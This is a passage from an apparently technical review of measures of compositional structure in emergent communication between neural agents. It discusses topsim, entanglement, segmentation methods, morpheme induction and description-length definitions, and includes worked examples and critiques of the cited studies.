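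| | Small | Medium | Large | Regular code | Random code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary test | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.5% | – | – |
| Accuracy, harder test | 73% | 82% | 81% | – | – |
| Synonymy | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Homonymy | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Freedom | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Entanglement | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Topsim | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
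| Posdis | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The agents' codes lie between the two constructed codes on every measure, although their low topsim and posdis alone would suggest very little structure. The regular code's topsim of 0.62 is odd, because the thesis describes a perfectly regular code as scoring close to 1 and doesn't explain the shortfall. An agent score of 0.21 is about a third of what the perfectly regular code scored under the same procedure, so it looks less poor than it does against a maximum of 1.

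Variation generally fell during training, measured from the least regular code in the first ten passes through the data to the code that generalised best. Entanglement dropped by 0.42 in small agents, 0.35 in medium ones and 0.13 in large ones. The other three measures dropped by about 0.2 in small agents and 0.13 in medium ones. In large agents, synonymy and freedom each fell by 0.01, well within the margin of error. The starting point is hard to interpret, though, because a sender that gives every object the same message also scores 0 on synonymy and freedom.

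Conklin and Smith fitted a series of regressions to the small agents' results, each covering 100 passes through the data, to relate variation to generalisation. Early in training, pairs with more regular codes did clearly better on the harder test, but this relationship weakened until it was no longer significant. After 100 passes, accuracy fell steeply as entanglement rose, while after 500 passes there was no visible pattern. They conclude that a code has to be regular enough for its task, but that more regularity brings no further gains. This would explain why Chaabouni and colleagues, who examined trained agents, found no correlation between generalisation and the usual scores.

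They also consider another explanation: regular codes may be easier for the receiver to learn, which would give some pairs a head start. They think this is less likely because the code keeps changing while the receiver learns it, but they have no experiment that separates the two explanations. Their results also don't show what happens in highly regular codes, since no run had an average variation below 0.43.

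Larger agents developed more variable codes. Network size correlated with all four measures (rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.69), but not significantly with accuracy on the harder test. Small and medium agents differed significantly only in synonymy, so most of the effect comes from the largest networks. Conklin and Smith connect the effect to research on human learners, which suggests that limited memory makes people regularise what they learn. Resnick and colleagues had earlier found that large networks could generalise with codes that looked non-compositional. Conklin and Smith think those codes were compositional but highly variable.

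The agents had room for variation, with about 309 million possible six-character messages, or nearly 20,000 for every meaning. Training may also have increased variation, since the sender's settings included entropy regularisation, a standard technique that rewards varied choices.

### Whether these codes were compositional

Conklin treats compositionality as something a code either has or lacks, and regularity as a matter of degree. Much of what researchers call compositionality is, in the thesis's terms, compositionality with maximal regularity. This distinction is useful, but Conklin and Smith take successful generalisation as evidence that a code is compositional, an assumption other researchers dispute. Their conclusion that every run produced a compositional code depends on it. The four measures can't determine whether the codes are compositional, because they give the wrapped code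 and a random code almost the same scores.

A plot of one small pair's code, the one with the highest freedom in its group (0.57), gives better evidence. Verbs tended to affect the start of the message, subjects the middle and objects the end, although the encoding varied from word to word. This code had a recognisable word order that its topsim of 0.28 would not have revealed. But this is a single example from the group with the least variation. The large agents' codes had an average entanglement of 0.80, so they could more easily follow rules of another kind.

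Too much variation can also leave a language unable to describe new combinations. Conklin imagines a language with a different word for "dog" depending on what the dog has in its mouth. Its speakers could pick the right dog from a line-up very efficiently, but would have no word for a dog carrying a smartphone. High variation in an agent code could be of this kind, and only testing the code on new combinations would reveal it. The four measures were also not very informative in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025), which applied them to its own agents' codes and found no clear trend across two datasets, apart from a small fall in entanglement with one method.

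### Testing a family of distances

Bailey and colleagues would rather keep topsim and change the distance it uses. One reason is that, to their knowledge, only topsim and generalisation have worked when nobody knows for certain which concepts the agents distinguish. For codes with free word order, they suggest replacing edit distance with Jaccard similarity, which ignores order. They know of no systematic test of such alternatives to edit distance. By their count, 24 of the 26 studies that report topsim use edit distance for the messages.

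The Jaccard distance between two messages is 1 minus the number of symbols they share, divided by the number of different symbols in both together. For hf and ih it is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3, and for hf and fh it is 0. Small codes with five colours and five shapes are enough to test the proposal by calculation:

| Code | Topsim, edit distance | Topsim, Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, same symbols in both positions | 1 | 0.64 |
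| Free order, one symbol per value | about 0.63 | 1 |
| Fixed order, two synonyms for every value | about 0.63 | about 0.63 |
| Wrapped entangled, separate symbols for each position | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Wrapped entangled, same symbols in both positions | −0.50 | −0.33 |

Jaccard distance ignores order, so it fully reveals the structure of the free-order code. With edit distance, two messages about blue objects look similar only if they happen to use the same order, which they do half the time. But Jaccard distance penalises the fixed-order code, in which "d at the front" and "d at the back" mean different things. It also doesn't help with synonyms, because it treats h and k as unrelated even if both mean blue. An analyst would first have to discover that they are interchangeable.

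Jaccard distance does not raise the wrapped code's score when each position has its own symbols. Two messages can then share a symbol only in the same position, so Jaccard distance ranks the pairs exactly as edit distance does. When both positions use the same digits, the score rises a little because Jaccard distance treats the messages for the green circle (0 2) and the green rectangle (2 0) as identical. This improves the correlation because the two objects share a colour, but it ignores the order that tells them apart.

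Even a distance designed for wrapped numbers fails. Place the values and the symbols on circles, so that 4 is next to 0, and measure straight lines between the points. If α and β are the angles between two objects' colours and between their shapes, the squared distances are

meanings: 4 − 2cos α − 2cos β
messages: 4 − 4cos α cos β

The distances between meanings and the distances between messages have a correlation of exactly 0 over all pairs, including each object with itself, and −0.2 for n = 5 without the self-pairs. Moving both colour and shape nearly halfway round their circles changes the meaning as much as possible but hardly changes the message. Straight-line distance worked for the unwrapped code only because, in that code, a large change in meaning always changes the message substantially.

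Changing how we measure the distance between meanings is more promising. Bailey and colleagues favour computing it from the agents' internal representations, as Garcia and colleagues did in 2022. If a sender represented objects by the difference and sum of their colour and shape numbers, the wrapped code would get a topsim of 1 when distance was measured on those features. This would show that the code is systematic relative to the sender's features.

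A family of distances also gives an analyst more chances to find a high score by luck. The analyst should therefore score each shuffled version of the code with every distance and keep the highest score. The code's own best score is convincing only if it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled versions' best scores.

### Interpreting a high entanglement score

Authors use "entanglement" to mean different things. Korbak and colleagues use it for a rule that makes every symbol depend on colour and shape together. Conklin and Smith use it for the degree to which the same positions carry several attributes. Later in the thesis, Conklin uses it for many-to-one mappings, in which different inputs get the same output. The wrapped code is entangled in the first two senses but not the third, and the free-order code is entangled only in the second.

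To find out what lies behind a high score, the analyst can have the sender describe each object many times. If m is the symbol in one position, c the colour and s the shape, the uncertainty that remains when only the colour is known has two parts:

H(m | c) = I(m; s | c) + H(m | c, s)

The first part is the variation that the shape explains, and the second is the variation that remains once the whole object is known. In the wrapped code with n = 5, all 2.32 bits belong to the first part. If a sender always puts the colour first and chooses at random between two words for blue, the one bit of uncertainty in that position belongs entirely to the second part.

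The second kind of variation is noise if it misleads the receiver. The analyst can check this by giving the receiver each version of the message for an object. If the receiver succeeds equally well with all of them, the versions are synonyms or alternative word orders, and the code may be perfectly systematic.

Variation that the other attribute explains could come from a rule or from an arbitrary list. In a holistic code, which gives each object one fixed, arbitrary message, the other attribute also explains all the variation. A high entanglement score is therefore evidence of structure only if a rule fitted to some of the attribute combinations predicts the messages for the rest.

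Redundancy can also produce a high entanglement score. Suppose a sender has 25 symbols, one for each combination of colour and shape, and sends the right one twice. Both positions carry both attributes, so entanglement is 1, but deleting either symbol loses no information. The wrapped code isn't redundant in this way, because decoding it takes both symbols.

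## Finding meaningful units that are not single symbols

The usual scores treat a single symbol as the smallest unit that can have a meaning, but in human languages, meaningless sounds combine into meaningful units, which combine into sentences. Linguists call this double articulation. For example, the word "apple" refers to a fruit, but none of its letters does. *The Emergence of Argument Structure in Artificial Languages* (Bosc and Vincent, 2022) points out that English itself would count as non-compositional under scores such as positional disentanglement, because single letters mean nothing.

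Most experiments avoid the problem by giving the agents enough symbols for every value. Agents with fewer symbols must build longer units. Suppose a code has only the symbols a, i, k, n, s and t, and uses *ka* for blue, *ti* for red, *ki* for circle, *ta* for square, *ni* for triangle and *sa* for ellipse:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | kaki | kata | kani | kasa |
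| Red | tiki | tita | tini | tisa |

This code is simple, with one unit per value in a fixed order. But k occurs in the units for both blue and circle, and a occurs in three units. The code's bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) is therefore only 0.38. Counting the two-symbol units instead of single symbols raises the score to the maximum of 1.

Other units are harder to spot. In "sang", the pattern *s_ng* identifies the verb and the *a* inside it marks the past tense. A fused unit such as Spanish *-amos* has clear boundaries but no separate parts for the attributes it expresses.

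### Cutting where the next symbol is hard to predict

In the mid-1950s, the linguist Zellig Harris noticed that the next sound is fairly predictable inside a unit and much less so at its end. His original procedure, which *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* describes, counts how many different sounds can follow each opening stretch of a sentence and puts boundaries at the peaks. The modern version, Harris's articulation scheme, replaces the count with the branching entropy of a string s:

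BE(s) = −Σ p(a | s) log₂ p(a | s)

Here p(a | s) is the probability that symbol a comes next after s, and the sum covers all symbols. The procedure for a message is as follows:

1. Take the first symbol and compute its branching entropy from every place where it occurs in the whole set of messages.
2. Add the next symbol to the string and compute the entropy again.
3. If the entropy has risen by more than a chosen threshold, put a boundary after the string.
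4. Continue to the end of the message, then start again from the second symbol, and so on.

In the eight messages above, *a* follows *k* four times and *i* follows it twice, so BE(*k*) is 0.92 bits. Four different symbols follow *ka*, once each, so BE(*ka*) is 2 bits. The entropy rises, so the procedure correctly puts a boundary after *ka*. Only *i* follows *kak*, so the entropy then drops to 0.

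The method needs enough variety in the messages to find boundaries. If we remove the triangles and ellipses, four messages remain, and the entropy is 1 bit after both *k* and *ka*. Because the entropy doesn't rise, the method finds no boundary, even though the rule of the code hasn't changed.

Ueda, Ishii and Miyao (2023), in *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme*, applied the procedure to agent codes and concluded that the codes lack meaningful word boundaries. Because the true boundaries are unknown, they used three indirect criteria, and the codes met none of them. If the boundaries were meaningful, objects with more attributes should get messages with more boundaries, attributes with more values should lead to a larger number of distinct segments, and topsim should be higher when computed over segments than over single symbols.

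*Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (Ueda and Taniguchi, 2023) argues that the usual training objective is part of the cause. It rewards only successful communication, which amounts to assuming beforehand that all possible messages are equally likely. Ueda and Taniguchi gave the receiver a language model that predicts each next symbol, and penalised messages to which this model assigned low probability. They tested five games with 4,096 objects each, ranging from two attributes with 64 values each to twelve attributes with two values each. The new codes met the first two criteria but failed the third, because topsim rose for segments but even more for single symbols.

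This failure is weak evidence against the segments, because even a code constructed entirely from uninterrupted units can fail the same criterion. For such a code, *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2025) reports a topsim of 0.61 for single symbols and only 0.36 for the segments that the entropy method produced. Agent codes may fail for the same reason. One likely cause is inconsistent cutting. If the method cuts a shared unit differently in two messages, the unit counts as a difference between them.

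### Merging frequent pairs

Gilberti and colleagues also use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm that many language models use to split text. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, turns that pair into a new unit, and repeats. In the eight messages, *ka* and *ti* occur four times each, *ki*, *ta*, *ni* and *sa* occur twice each, and every other pair, such as *ak*, occurs once. Six merges therefore produce exactly the six units. BPE also works on the reduced set of four messages, where the entropy method found nothing.

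A seventh merge would join a colour to a shape, and further merges would eventually produce a list of whole messages, so the analyst has to decide when to stop. Gilberti and colleagues stop at 96 units, about twice the number of values in their games.

Neither method uses the meanings of the messages, so a separate check is needed to see whether the segments are meaningful. Gilberti and colleagues divide the bosdis for segments by the bosdis for single symbols and treat a ratio above 1 as a sign that the segments are meaningful. For the eight messages, the ratio is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. They also use the average number of BPE segments per message to measure concatenativity, the degree to which units are uninterrupted strings placed end to end. Fewer segments mean a more concatenative code.

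### Results on codes with known units

Gilberti and colleagues tested their measures on constructed codes, with eight random versions of each. The last column shows how many passes through the data a new receiver needed to reach 99% accuracy.

| Constructed code | Topsim | Bosdis ratio, BPE | Segments per message | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenative | 0.63 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Non-concatenative | 0.62 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 5 |
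| Fused | 0.24 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 29 |
| Reordering | 0.23 | 89 | 4.1 | 20 |
| Fully overlapping units | 0.00 | 7,461 | 5.0 | over 100 |
| Random | 0.00 | 8.3 | 5.0 | over 100 |

Topsim doesn't distinguish the first two codes because it depends on how many symbols differ between two messages, and that number is much the same whether the differing symbols are adjacent or separated. The recurrent networks used as receivers learnt both codes equally fast. Interrupted units evidently don't hinder such networks, even though both segmentation methods fail to find them.

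In the fused code, changing one attribute can replace a whole unit that also expresses another attribute, so similar objects often get quite different messages. Receivers still learnt this code in about 29 passes, while none learnt the random code within 100.

The fully overlapping code resembles the wrapped entangled code. Each value has a string as long as the message, and the sender adds the strings position by position, with the sums wrapping round. The rule is short, but the code's topsim, segment count and learning time are indistinguishable from those of a random code. Gilberti and colleagues remark that this kind of compositionality may not matter in practice, which is true for receivers like theirs but doesn't mean that the code lacks rules.

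The bosdis ratio has a serious flaw, which is that random codes score 8.3, higher than perfectly concatenative ones. Their bosdis for single symbols is close to 0, so even a tiny chance improvement from some segments makes the ratio very large. Gilberti and colleagues reply that a random code is easy to recognise from its topsim of 0, and that a ratio below 1 is still a good sign of interrupted units. But the overlapping code also has a topsim of 0, so topsim cannot distinguish it from a random code. Their claim that agent codes have meaningful segments, contrary to Ueda, Ishii and Miyao, also depends largely on ratios above 1. Gilberti and colleagues have good reason to reject the earlier criterion, but their replacement is not strict enough to settle whether agent codes have such segments.

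The methods depend heavily on units being uninterrupted, as tests on real languages show. Gilberti and colleagues drew 50 small samples of verb forms from Spanish and 50 from Arabic, each covering a set of verbs in several tenses and persons. The ratio exceeded 1 in 76% of the Spanish samples with the entropy method and in 74% with BPE. For Arabic, which often interleaves a verb's root with its grammatical pattern, the figures were 8% and 0%. An analyst relying on these methods would conclude that most of the Arabic samples had no meaningful parts.

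### Measuring fusion with topsim

To detect fusion, Gilberti and colleagues treat two attributes as one. If tense has two values and person has three, the fused attribute has six. They recompute topsim with each possible pair of attributes merged and keep the highest result, called fused topsim. If the code fuses two attributes, merging them should raise the score. If it doesn't, merging should lower the score. Fused topsim minus ordinary topsim was about −0.24 for the concatenative code, +0.18 for the fused code and 0 for the random one.

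They then trained agents to describe objects in messages of nine symbols, using an alphabet of eight. In one game, the objects had three attributes with 16 values each. In the others, the objects were modeled on verbs, with one attribute of 42 values (the "root") and one to three attributes with few values (the "grammar").

| Values per attribute | Topsim | Fused minus ordinary topsim |
|---|---|---|
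| 16 × 16 × 16 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| 42 × 2 × 3 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| 42 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 0.09 | +0.04 |

In six of the eight codes for the 42 × 2 × 3 game, the best pair to merge was the two attributes with the fewest values. Human languages similarly often fuse grammatical attributes with each other but seldom fuse a root with grammar, as English does in "went". Gilberti and colleagues suggest that the number of extra units needed explains this. Two tenses and three persons need five separate units or six fused ones, whereas fusing 42 roots with three persons would raise the number from 45 to 126.

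The result is plausible, but fused topsim can rise without any fusion. For example, a code for the 42 × 2 × 3 game that has one symbol for each root and omits tense and person has a topsim of 0.15. Merging tense and person raises the score to 0.30, only because the attributes the code omits now count for less in the distance between meanings. The agents' codes did convey grammar, but Gilberti and colleagues gave the root 90% of the weight in training, so the agents may well have used most of their symbols for it. A difference near 0 is therefore ambiguous, particularly when the ordinary topsim is low.

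A more direct test would be whether the code's units carry over to new roots but not to new pairs of tense and person.

### A rule about pronunciation

Spoken languages forbid some sequences of sounds. Gilberti and colleagues imitated this by numbering the symbols and penalising the sender whenever two even or two odd symbols were adjacent. They found statistically significant drops in the average number of BPE segments, from 3.8 to 3.5 in the game with three equal attributes and from 3.3 to 2.3 in the 42 × 2 × 3 game. They conclude that pressure for easy articulation favours concatenative codes.

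Another explanation they give is that messages are easier to compress when odd and even symbols alternate regularly, whatever the messages mean. The arithmetic makes this a strong alternative. An alphabet of eight symbols allows about 134 million nine-symbol messages, but only 524,288 of them alternate. Alternation also cuts the number of possible neighbouring pairs from 64 to 32, which leaves room in a list of 96 units for many more three-symbol strings. Even random messages would therefore need fewer segments if they alternated.

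The number of segments also doesn't depend on meaning, since it would stay the same if we shuffled the messages among the objects. A fair control would be a set of random messages that obey the alternation rule. We could conclude that the rule made the code more concatenative only if the code had fewer segments than these random messages. In the games modelled on verbs, only three of the seven successful codes under the rule had a bosdis ratio above 1, which also suggests that some of the new segments had no meaning.

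### Pairing strings with meanings

A method that uses the meanings from the start avoids some of these problems. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, look for morphemes, the smallest pairs of a form and a meaning. Their algorithm, CSAR (for Count, Select, Ablate, Repeat), works as follows:

1. List every unbroken string of symbols in the messages as a possible form, and every set of values that occur together as a possible meaning.
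2. For each form and meaning, compute the mutual information between the presence of the form in a message and the presence of the meaning in its object.
3. Add the pair with the highest result to the inventory.
4. Delete this form and this meaning wherever they occur together.
5. Repeat with what remains, but never let a pair's weight rise above its earlier value.

In the eight messages, *ka* occurs in every message about a blue object and in no others, so *ka* and "blue" share 1 bit, the maximum possible. The same is true of *ti* and "red". Once the algorithm has deleted both, *k* occurs only in messages about circles, so *k* and *ki* fit "circle" equally well. But before the deletions, *k* also occurred in *ka*, so it shared only 0.20 bits with "circle", compared with 0.81 for *ki*. The limit in the last step preserves this difference, so the algorithm correctly chooses *ki*.

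Boldt and Mortensen tested CSAR on generated languages with known morphemes, adding complications such as synonyms, meaningless symbols, free order and forms with several meanings at once. They scored each algorithm's inventory of morphemes by the harmonic mean of the share of its entries that were correct and the share of true morphemes it contained. CSAR averaged 0.79, while the better of two older algorithms for aligning words in translations reached 0.38. With credit for near misses, the scores were 0.90 and 0.73. CSAR did worst when there were few messages, when forms overlapped or when forms expressed several values together.

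CSAR also gave sensible results for human language. From English words it recovered *-ed* for the past tense, and from image captions it learnt that "skier" goes with a person and skis together. It can list fused units like "skier" because a meaning can contain more than one value. Some of its least certain entries were wrong, such as one that paired a final *s* with "boy".

Boldt and Mortensen then applied CSAR to codes from five games. In the first two, the sender saw lists of attribute values. The other three were Mu and Goodman's games with coloured shapes.

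| Game | Entries | Symbols per form | Values per meaning | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four attributes, four values each | 223 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| Eight yes-or-no attributes | 156 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| Reference | 1,124 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Set reference | 396 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| Concept | 351 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.17 |

Forms averaged well over one symbol in length in every game, so an analyst can't safely treat each symbol as a word. Synonyms were more common than forms with several meanings. Boldt and Mortensen attribute this to training, which penalises ambiguity but not redundancy.

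Boldt and Mortensen also take the small size of the meanings as a sign of considerable compositionality, but the inventories give reasons to doubt this. The first game has only 256 possible objects, so its inventory of 223 entries is nearly as long as a dictionary listing a whole message for each object, although some of the entries are rare. The reference game has the smallest meanings, yet its inventory starts by pairing the single symbol 29 with six different values (ellipse, grey, green, rectangle, triangle and white), so the symbol is hardly a word for any of them. The algorithm always produces some inventory, and they report no run on shuffled messages to show how large an inventory to expect from a code without rules.

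### Testing for concatenation without cutting

Bosc and Vincent avoid segmentation by getting the agents to produce the parts separately. Their agents describe events with up to three participants in different roles, such as a company selling securities. Both agents know the kind of event, and the receiver also sees some of the participants. Because long messages carry a penalty, the sender tends to describe only the participants the receiver can't see.

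The analyst can therefore hide one participant and record a message m₁, hide only another and record m₂, and then hide both and record m\*. If the code forms sentences by placing phrases end to end, joining m₁ and m₂ in one order or the other should work about as well as m\*. Let L(m) be the receiver's error in reconstructing the event from message m. Then

concatenability = average of [L(m\*) − min(L(m₁m₂), L(m₂m₁))]

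A score near 0 means the joined phrases are as informative as the real message, and a negative score means they are less informative. A second version measures how likely the sender is to produce the joined message. The average difference between L(m₁m₂) and L(m₂m₁) shows how much the order matters.

Bosc and Vincent compared agents that process each participant as a unit with agents that receive all the features as one flat list. Over 100 runs, the receiver's score averaged −3.2 for the first kind and −6.1 for the second. The normal error with two hidden participants was about 14 for the first kind and 16 for the second, so joining phrases raised it by roughly a quarter for the first and well over a third for the second. Order also mattered more to receivers of the first kind. The sender's score improved only from −29 to −26, which was not statistically significant.

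In one code, the sender partially concatenated the phrases for two participants. It described one as 24 79 25 and the other as 105 16 105, and sent 105 79 24 for both together. The order of the participants is clear and the symbols come from the separate phrases, but the sender shortened both phrases and reversed part of one. A search for exact strings would miss this relationship.

The method requires a game in which the receiver sometimes lacks only part of the information. Bosc and Vincent doubt that this is realistic for attributes such as colour and shape, since people usually perceive them together. This need not concern an analyst who only wants to examine a code. Barrett and colleagues' game with black or white cats and dogs already produces separate messages for colour and for animal.

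A score may be low because the phrases interrupt each other, because a fused unit replaces them, or because the code is holistic. A high score gives no information about the structure inside each phrase.

### Gaps and operators

CSAR could in principle search for interrupted forms, and Boldt and Mortensen suggest patterns such as "x, then anything, then z". This is difficult because there are so many candidates. A message of nine symbols has 45 unbroken strings but 511 possible selections of positions. For 32 symbols, the numbers are 528 and about 4.3 billion. Some patterns will match a meaning by chance, so the analyst would need to test any pattern on messages not used in the search.

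Allowing gaps would not help with the wrapped entangled code. In that code, only a complete message identifies a colour or a shape, so CSAR would list every message as a separate morpheme and make the code look holistic.

An operator may have no string of its own. In Gilberti and colleagues' reordering code, one value is expressed only by changing the order of the symbols in another value's string. Receivers learnt this code in about 20 passes, but no method that assigns meanings to strings can list the operator. CSAR has a further problem with operators because it represents a meaning as an unordered set. "Blue or not red" and "red or not blue" become the same set of four elements, so even if CSAR found a form for "not", it could not show what "not" applied to.

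In the inventory for the concept game, the most certain entries include 7 7 for "not blue", 6 6 for "not red", 4 5 for "not yellow" and 3 6 for "not grey". These may be four unrelated words, or they may come from an operation that changes each colour's message in a regular way. To find out, an analyst could compare the sender's messages for "blue" and "not blue", do the same for red and yellow, and check whether the change predicts the message for "not grey" from the one for "grey". Mu and Goodman's ACRe learns such operations from whole messages, without segmenting them.

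## Measuring structure by length of description

An analyst who searches for strings, vectors or interchangeable symbols has to guess beforehand what form a code's parts will take. Measuring the length of the code's description requires a weaker guess, because a short list of parts and a few rules will reproduce all the messages of a code that follows rules, whatever the parts look like. If a code follows no rules, its shortest description is hardly shorter than the full list of its messages.

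### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x and then stops. Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. A string of a million ones has very low complexity, because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that outputs them is much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence.

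The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. It is small if y contains most of the information in x.

No procedure can compute K(x) for every x, but the length of any program that outputs x is an upper limit on it. K(x) also depends on the programming language, but switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever x is, because each language can run a program that simulates the other.

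### Three codes for 625 objects

Suppose a code uses two-symbol messages to describe every combination of 25 colours and 25 shapes, and each position has its own set of 25 symbols. Specifying one symbol takes log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. A full lookup table has 625 messages, or 1,250 symbols, so it takes 5,805 bits.

The trivial code needs only a 232-bit dictionary, with one symbol for each of the 50 values, and a rule for combining the symbols. The wrapped entangled code, whose symbols stand for c − s and c + s modulo 25, needs a dictionary of the same size for the 25 differences and 25 sums. If the colours and shapes have no agreed numbering, the description must also include one. There are 25! ways to order 25 colours, so an ordering takes log₂ 25! = 83.7 bits, and ordering both the colours and the shapes takes 167 bits.

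To count the rules as well, we use 8 bits for each character, as in ordinary text. In the rules, A and B are the two halves of the dictionary, T is the full table, c and s are the numbers assigned to the colour and the shape, and % gives the remainder after division.

| Code | Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for the lists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | `T(c,s)` | 48 | 5,805 | 5,853 |
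| Trivial | `A(c)B(s)` | 64 | 232 | 296 |
| Wrapped, numbering known | `A((c-s)%25)B((c+s)%25)` | 176 | 232 | 408 |
| Wrapped, numbering stated | the same | 176 | 400 | 576 |

Even with its numbering, the wrapped code takes less than a tenth of the space the table does. It did no better than an arbitrary list on the usual scores and additive TRE, but by description length it is much closer to the trivial code.

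The figure for the holistic code is slightly too high. If no two objects share a message, there are 625! possible codes, and about 4,909 bits are enough to identify one of them. There are fewer than 2⁵⁷⁷ programs of 576 bits or less, so a code drawn at random has less than one chance in 2⁴³³² of having a description that short. A short description is therefore practically conclusive evidence that the code is not an arbitrary list, provided that the analyst chose the description language before seeing the code.

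### Charging for the composition function

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, turn this idea into a definition. They start from a set of meanings Z, typically vectors of activity in a neural network. They assume that the shortest program for a compositional Z first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each meaning and then converts the sentences into meanings. The length of this program has four terms:

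K(Z) = K(p) + K(W | p) + K(f) + K(Z | W, f)

- K(p) is the complexity of the language p, which gives the probability of each sentence.
- K(W | p) is the number of bits needed to write the sentences W, with fewer bits for more probable sentences.
- K(f) is the complexity of the semantics f, the function that converts a sentence into a meaning.
- K(Z | W, f) is the number of bits needed to correct the errors f makes.

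The compositionality of Z is the whole length divided by the part that remains when the sentences are known:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W) = K(Z) / [K(f) + K(Z | W, f)]

In *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues describe a compositional representation as "both expressive and describable as a simple function of parts".

The theory has two versions of the score. In the first, W is whatever set of sentences makes the program shortest. In the second, W is an existing language. The second version suits agent codes, with the objects as Z and the sender's messages as W. The function f then maps messages to objects, as a receiver does, whereas TRE rebuilds messages from objects.

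The term K(f) deals with the main weakness of TRE, which is that for any code, some composition function fits. A function that just lists the answers is as long as the list. With a vocabulary of V words and sentences of M words, an arbitrary function needs V^M entries, while a function that gives each word its own contribution needs only V.

The numerator deals with another weakness of TRE, which gives a perfect score to a sender that always sends the same message. Under the new definition, that sender's messages don't help to describe the objects, so K(Z | W) equals K(Z) and the score is 1, the minimum.

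For the codes above, specifying 625 objects takes 625 × log₂ 625 = 5,805 bits, the same as the table of messages. Decoding the trivial code takes 296 bits, so its score is about 20. Decoding the wrapped code requires a slightly longer formula, because the receiver has to halve numbers modulo 25 (multiply them by 13). The total is 624 bits, so the score is about 9. The holistic code scores about 1.

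These scores depend on the size of the code. If we ignore the length of the rule's description, a trivial code for two attributes with n values each scores exactly n, so the best score is 25 here but only 8 for a code with eight colours and eight shapes. Elmoznino and colleagues want expressive systems to score higher, but this means analysts can't directly compare scores from games of different sizes.

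### Tests on synthetic data, agents and natural languages

Elmoznino and colleagues first tested C(Z) on artificial meanings. They generated 1,000 sentences of 16 words from a ten-word vocabulary, and used a lookup table to turn each sentence into a vector of 64 numbers that served as its meaning. The table holds 40 numbers if each word has its own entry, 800 if each pair of words does, and 160,000 if each group of four does. C(Z) fell as the groups grew, as it should when a word's meaning depends more on its context.

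C(Z) also rose with the length of the sentences, fell as the vectors became longer, and was highest at an intermediate vocabulary size. Topsim fell with sentence length and rose with vector length. In a second set of tests, the sentences followed a grammar, with a separate operation for each grammatical rule. C(Z) fell as the number of rules grew, while topsim varied considerably between random draws from the same grammar.

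These tests were meant to show that the formula agrees with its authors' intuitions, and they do. They don't show that anyone could use it to recover an unknown structure. Elmoznino and colleagues also describe the complexities as exact, but they calculated the length of the program that generated the data, which is not always the shortest program. For example, with groups of four words, the table of 160,000 numbers is longer than the 64,000 numbers it produces.

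For agent codes, they had to estimate K(Z | W), and used a method called prequential coding:

1. Record a first batch of objects in full.
2. Train a neural network to predict these objects from their messages.
3. Use its predictions to encode the next batch. An object to which the network gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Add the new batch to the training data, train again, and continue to the end.

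The estimate is the sum of the description lengths of all the batches. If the code follows a rule that the network can learn, later batches have very short descriptions.

The agents communicated about 64 objects, each with two attributes of eight possible values, using two-symbol messages from a vocabulary of eight. Some agents went through iterated learning, in which the experimenters periodically reset the networks and trained the new ones on the previous generation's messages. Over five random seeds, these agents' codes scored higher than those of ordinary agents, and topsim gave the same ranking. The ordinary agents' codes scored 1, which Elmoznino and colleagues interpret as an entirely arbitrary mapping. They consider this an advantage over topsim, whose absolute values are harder to interpret.

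That interpretation is too strong. Prequential coding gives an upper limit on K(Z | W), so a score of 1 means only that this network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, found no rule it could use. The paper also does not explain how the totals for K(Z) and K(Z | W) came to be on the same scale. The formula for K(Z) counts each of the 64 objects once, which gives 384 bits, while the estimate for K(Z | W) used 3,200 pairs, with 50 messages for every object.

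For natural languages, Elmoznino and colleagues used a model to translate 414,010 English image captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. They used vectors from a multilingual language model to represent the meanings. The four languages had very similar scores, with Japanese slightly higher than the others. Topsim was near 0 for most of them but −0.2 for Japanese.

This is weak evidence that the languages are equally compositional. Elmoznino and colleagues assumed that K(Z) was the same for all of them, so they could compare only relative scores. They kept the model's existing word vectors, so the estimate left out most of the bits needed to learn what words mean. They also acknowledge that the quality of the translations and vectors may differ between languages. All the captions came from English, and the translations may preserve some of its phrasing.

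### New structure from joining parts

A newer definition, from *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026), instead measures the structure that appears when we consider the parts of an object together. The object can be a text, an image or any other data, and does not need a separate set of meanings. Elmoznino and Lajoie introduced the approach in an earlier blog post, *Defining and quantifying compositional structure*.

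Kolmogorov complexity alone would not work for this purpose, because it is highest for random strings, which have no structure. The 2026 paper therefore splits the shortest description into a model, which captures the regularities, and the remaining details:

total length = K(m) + bits needed for the data once the model m is known

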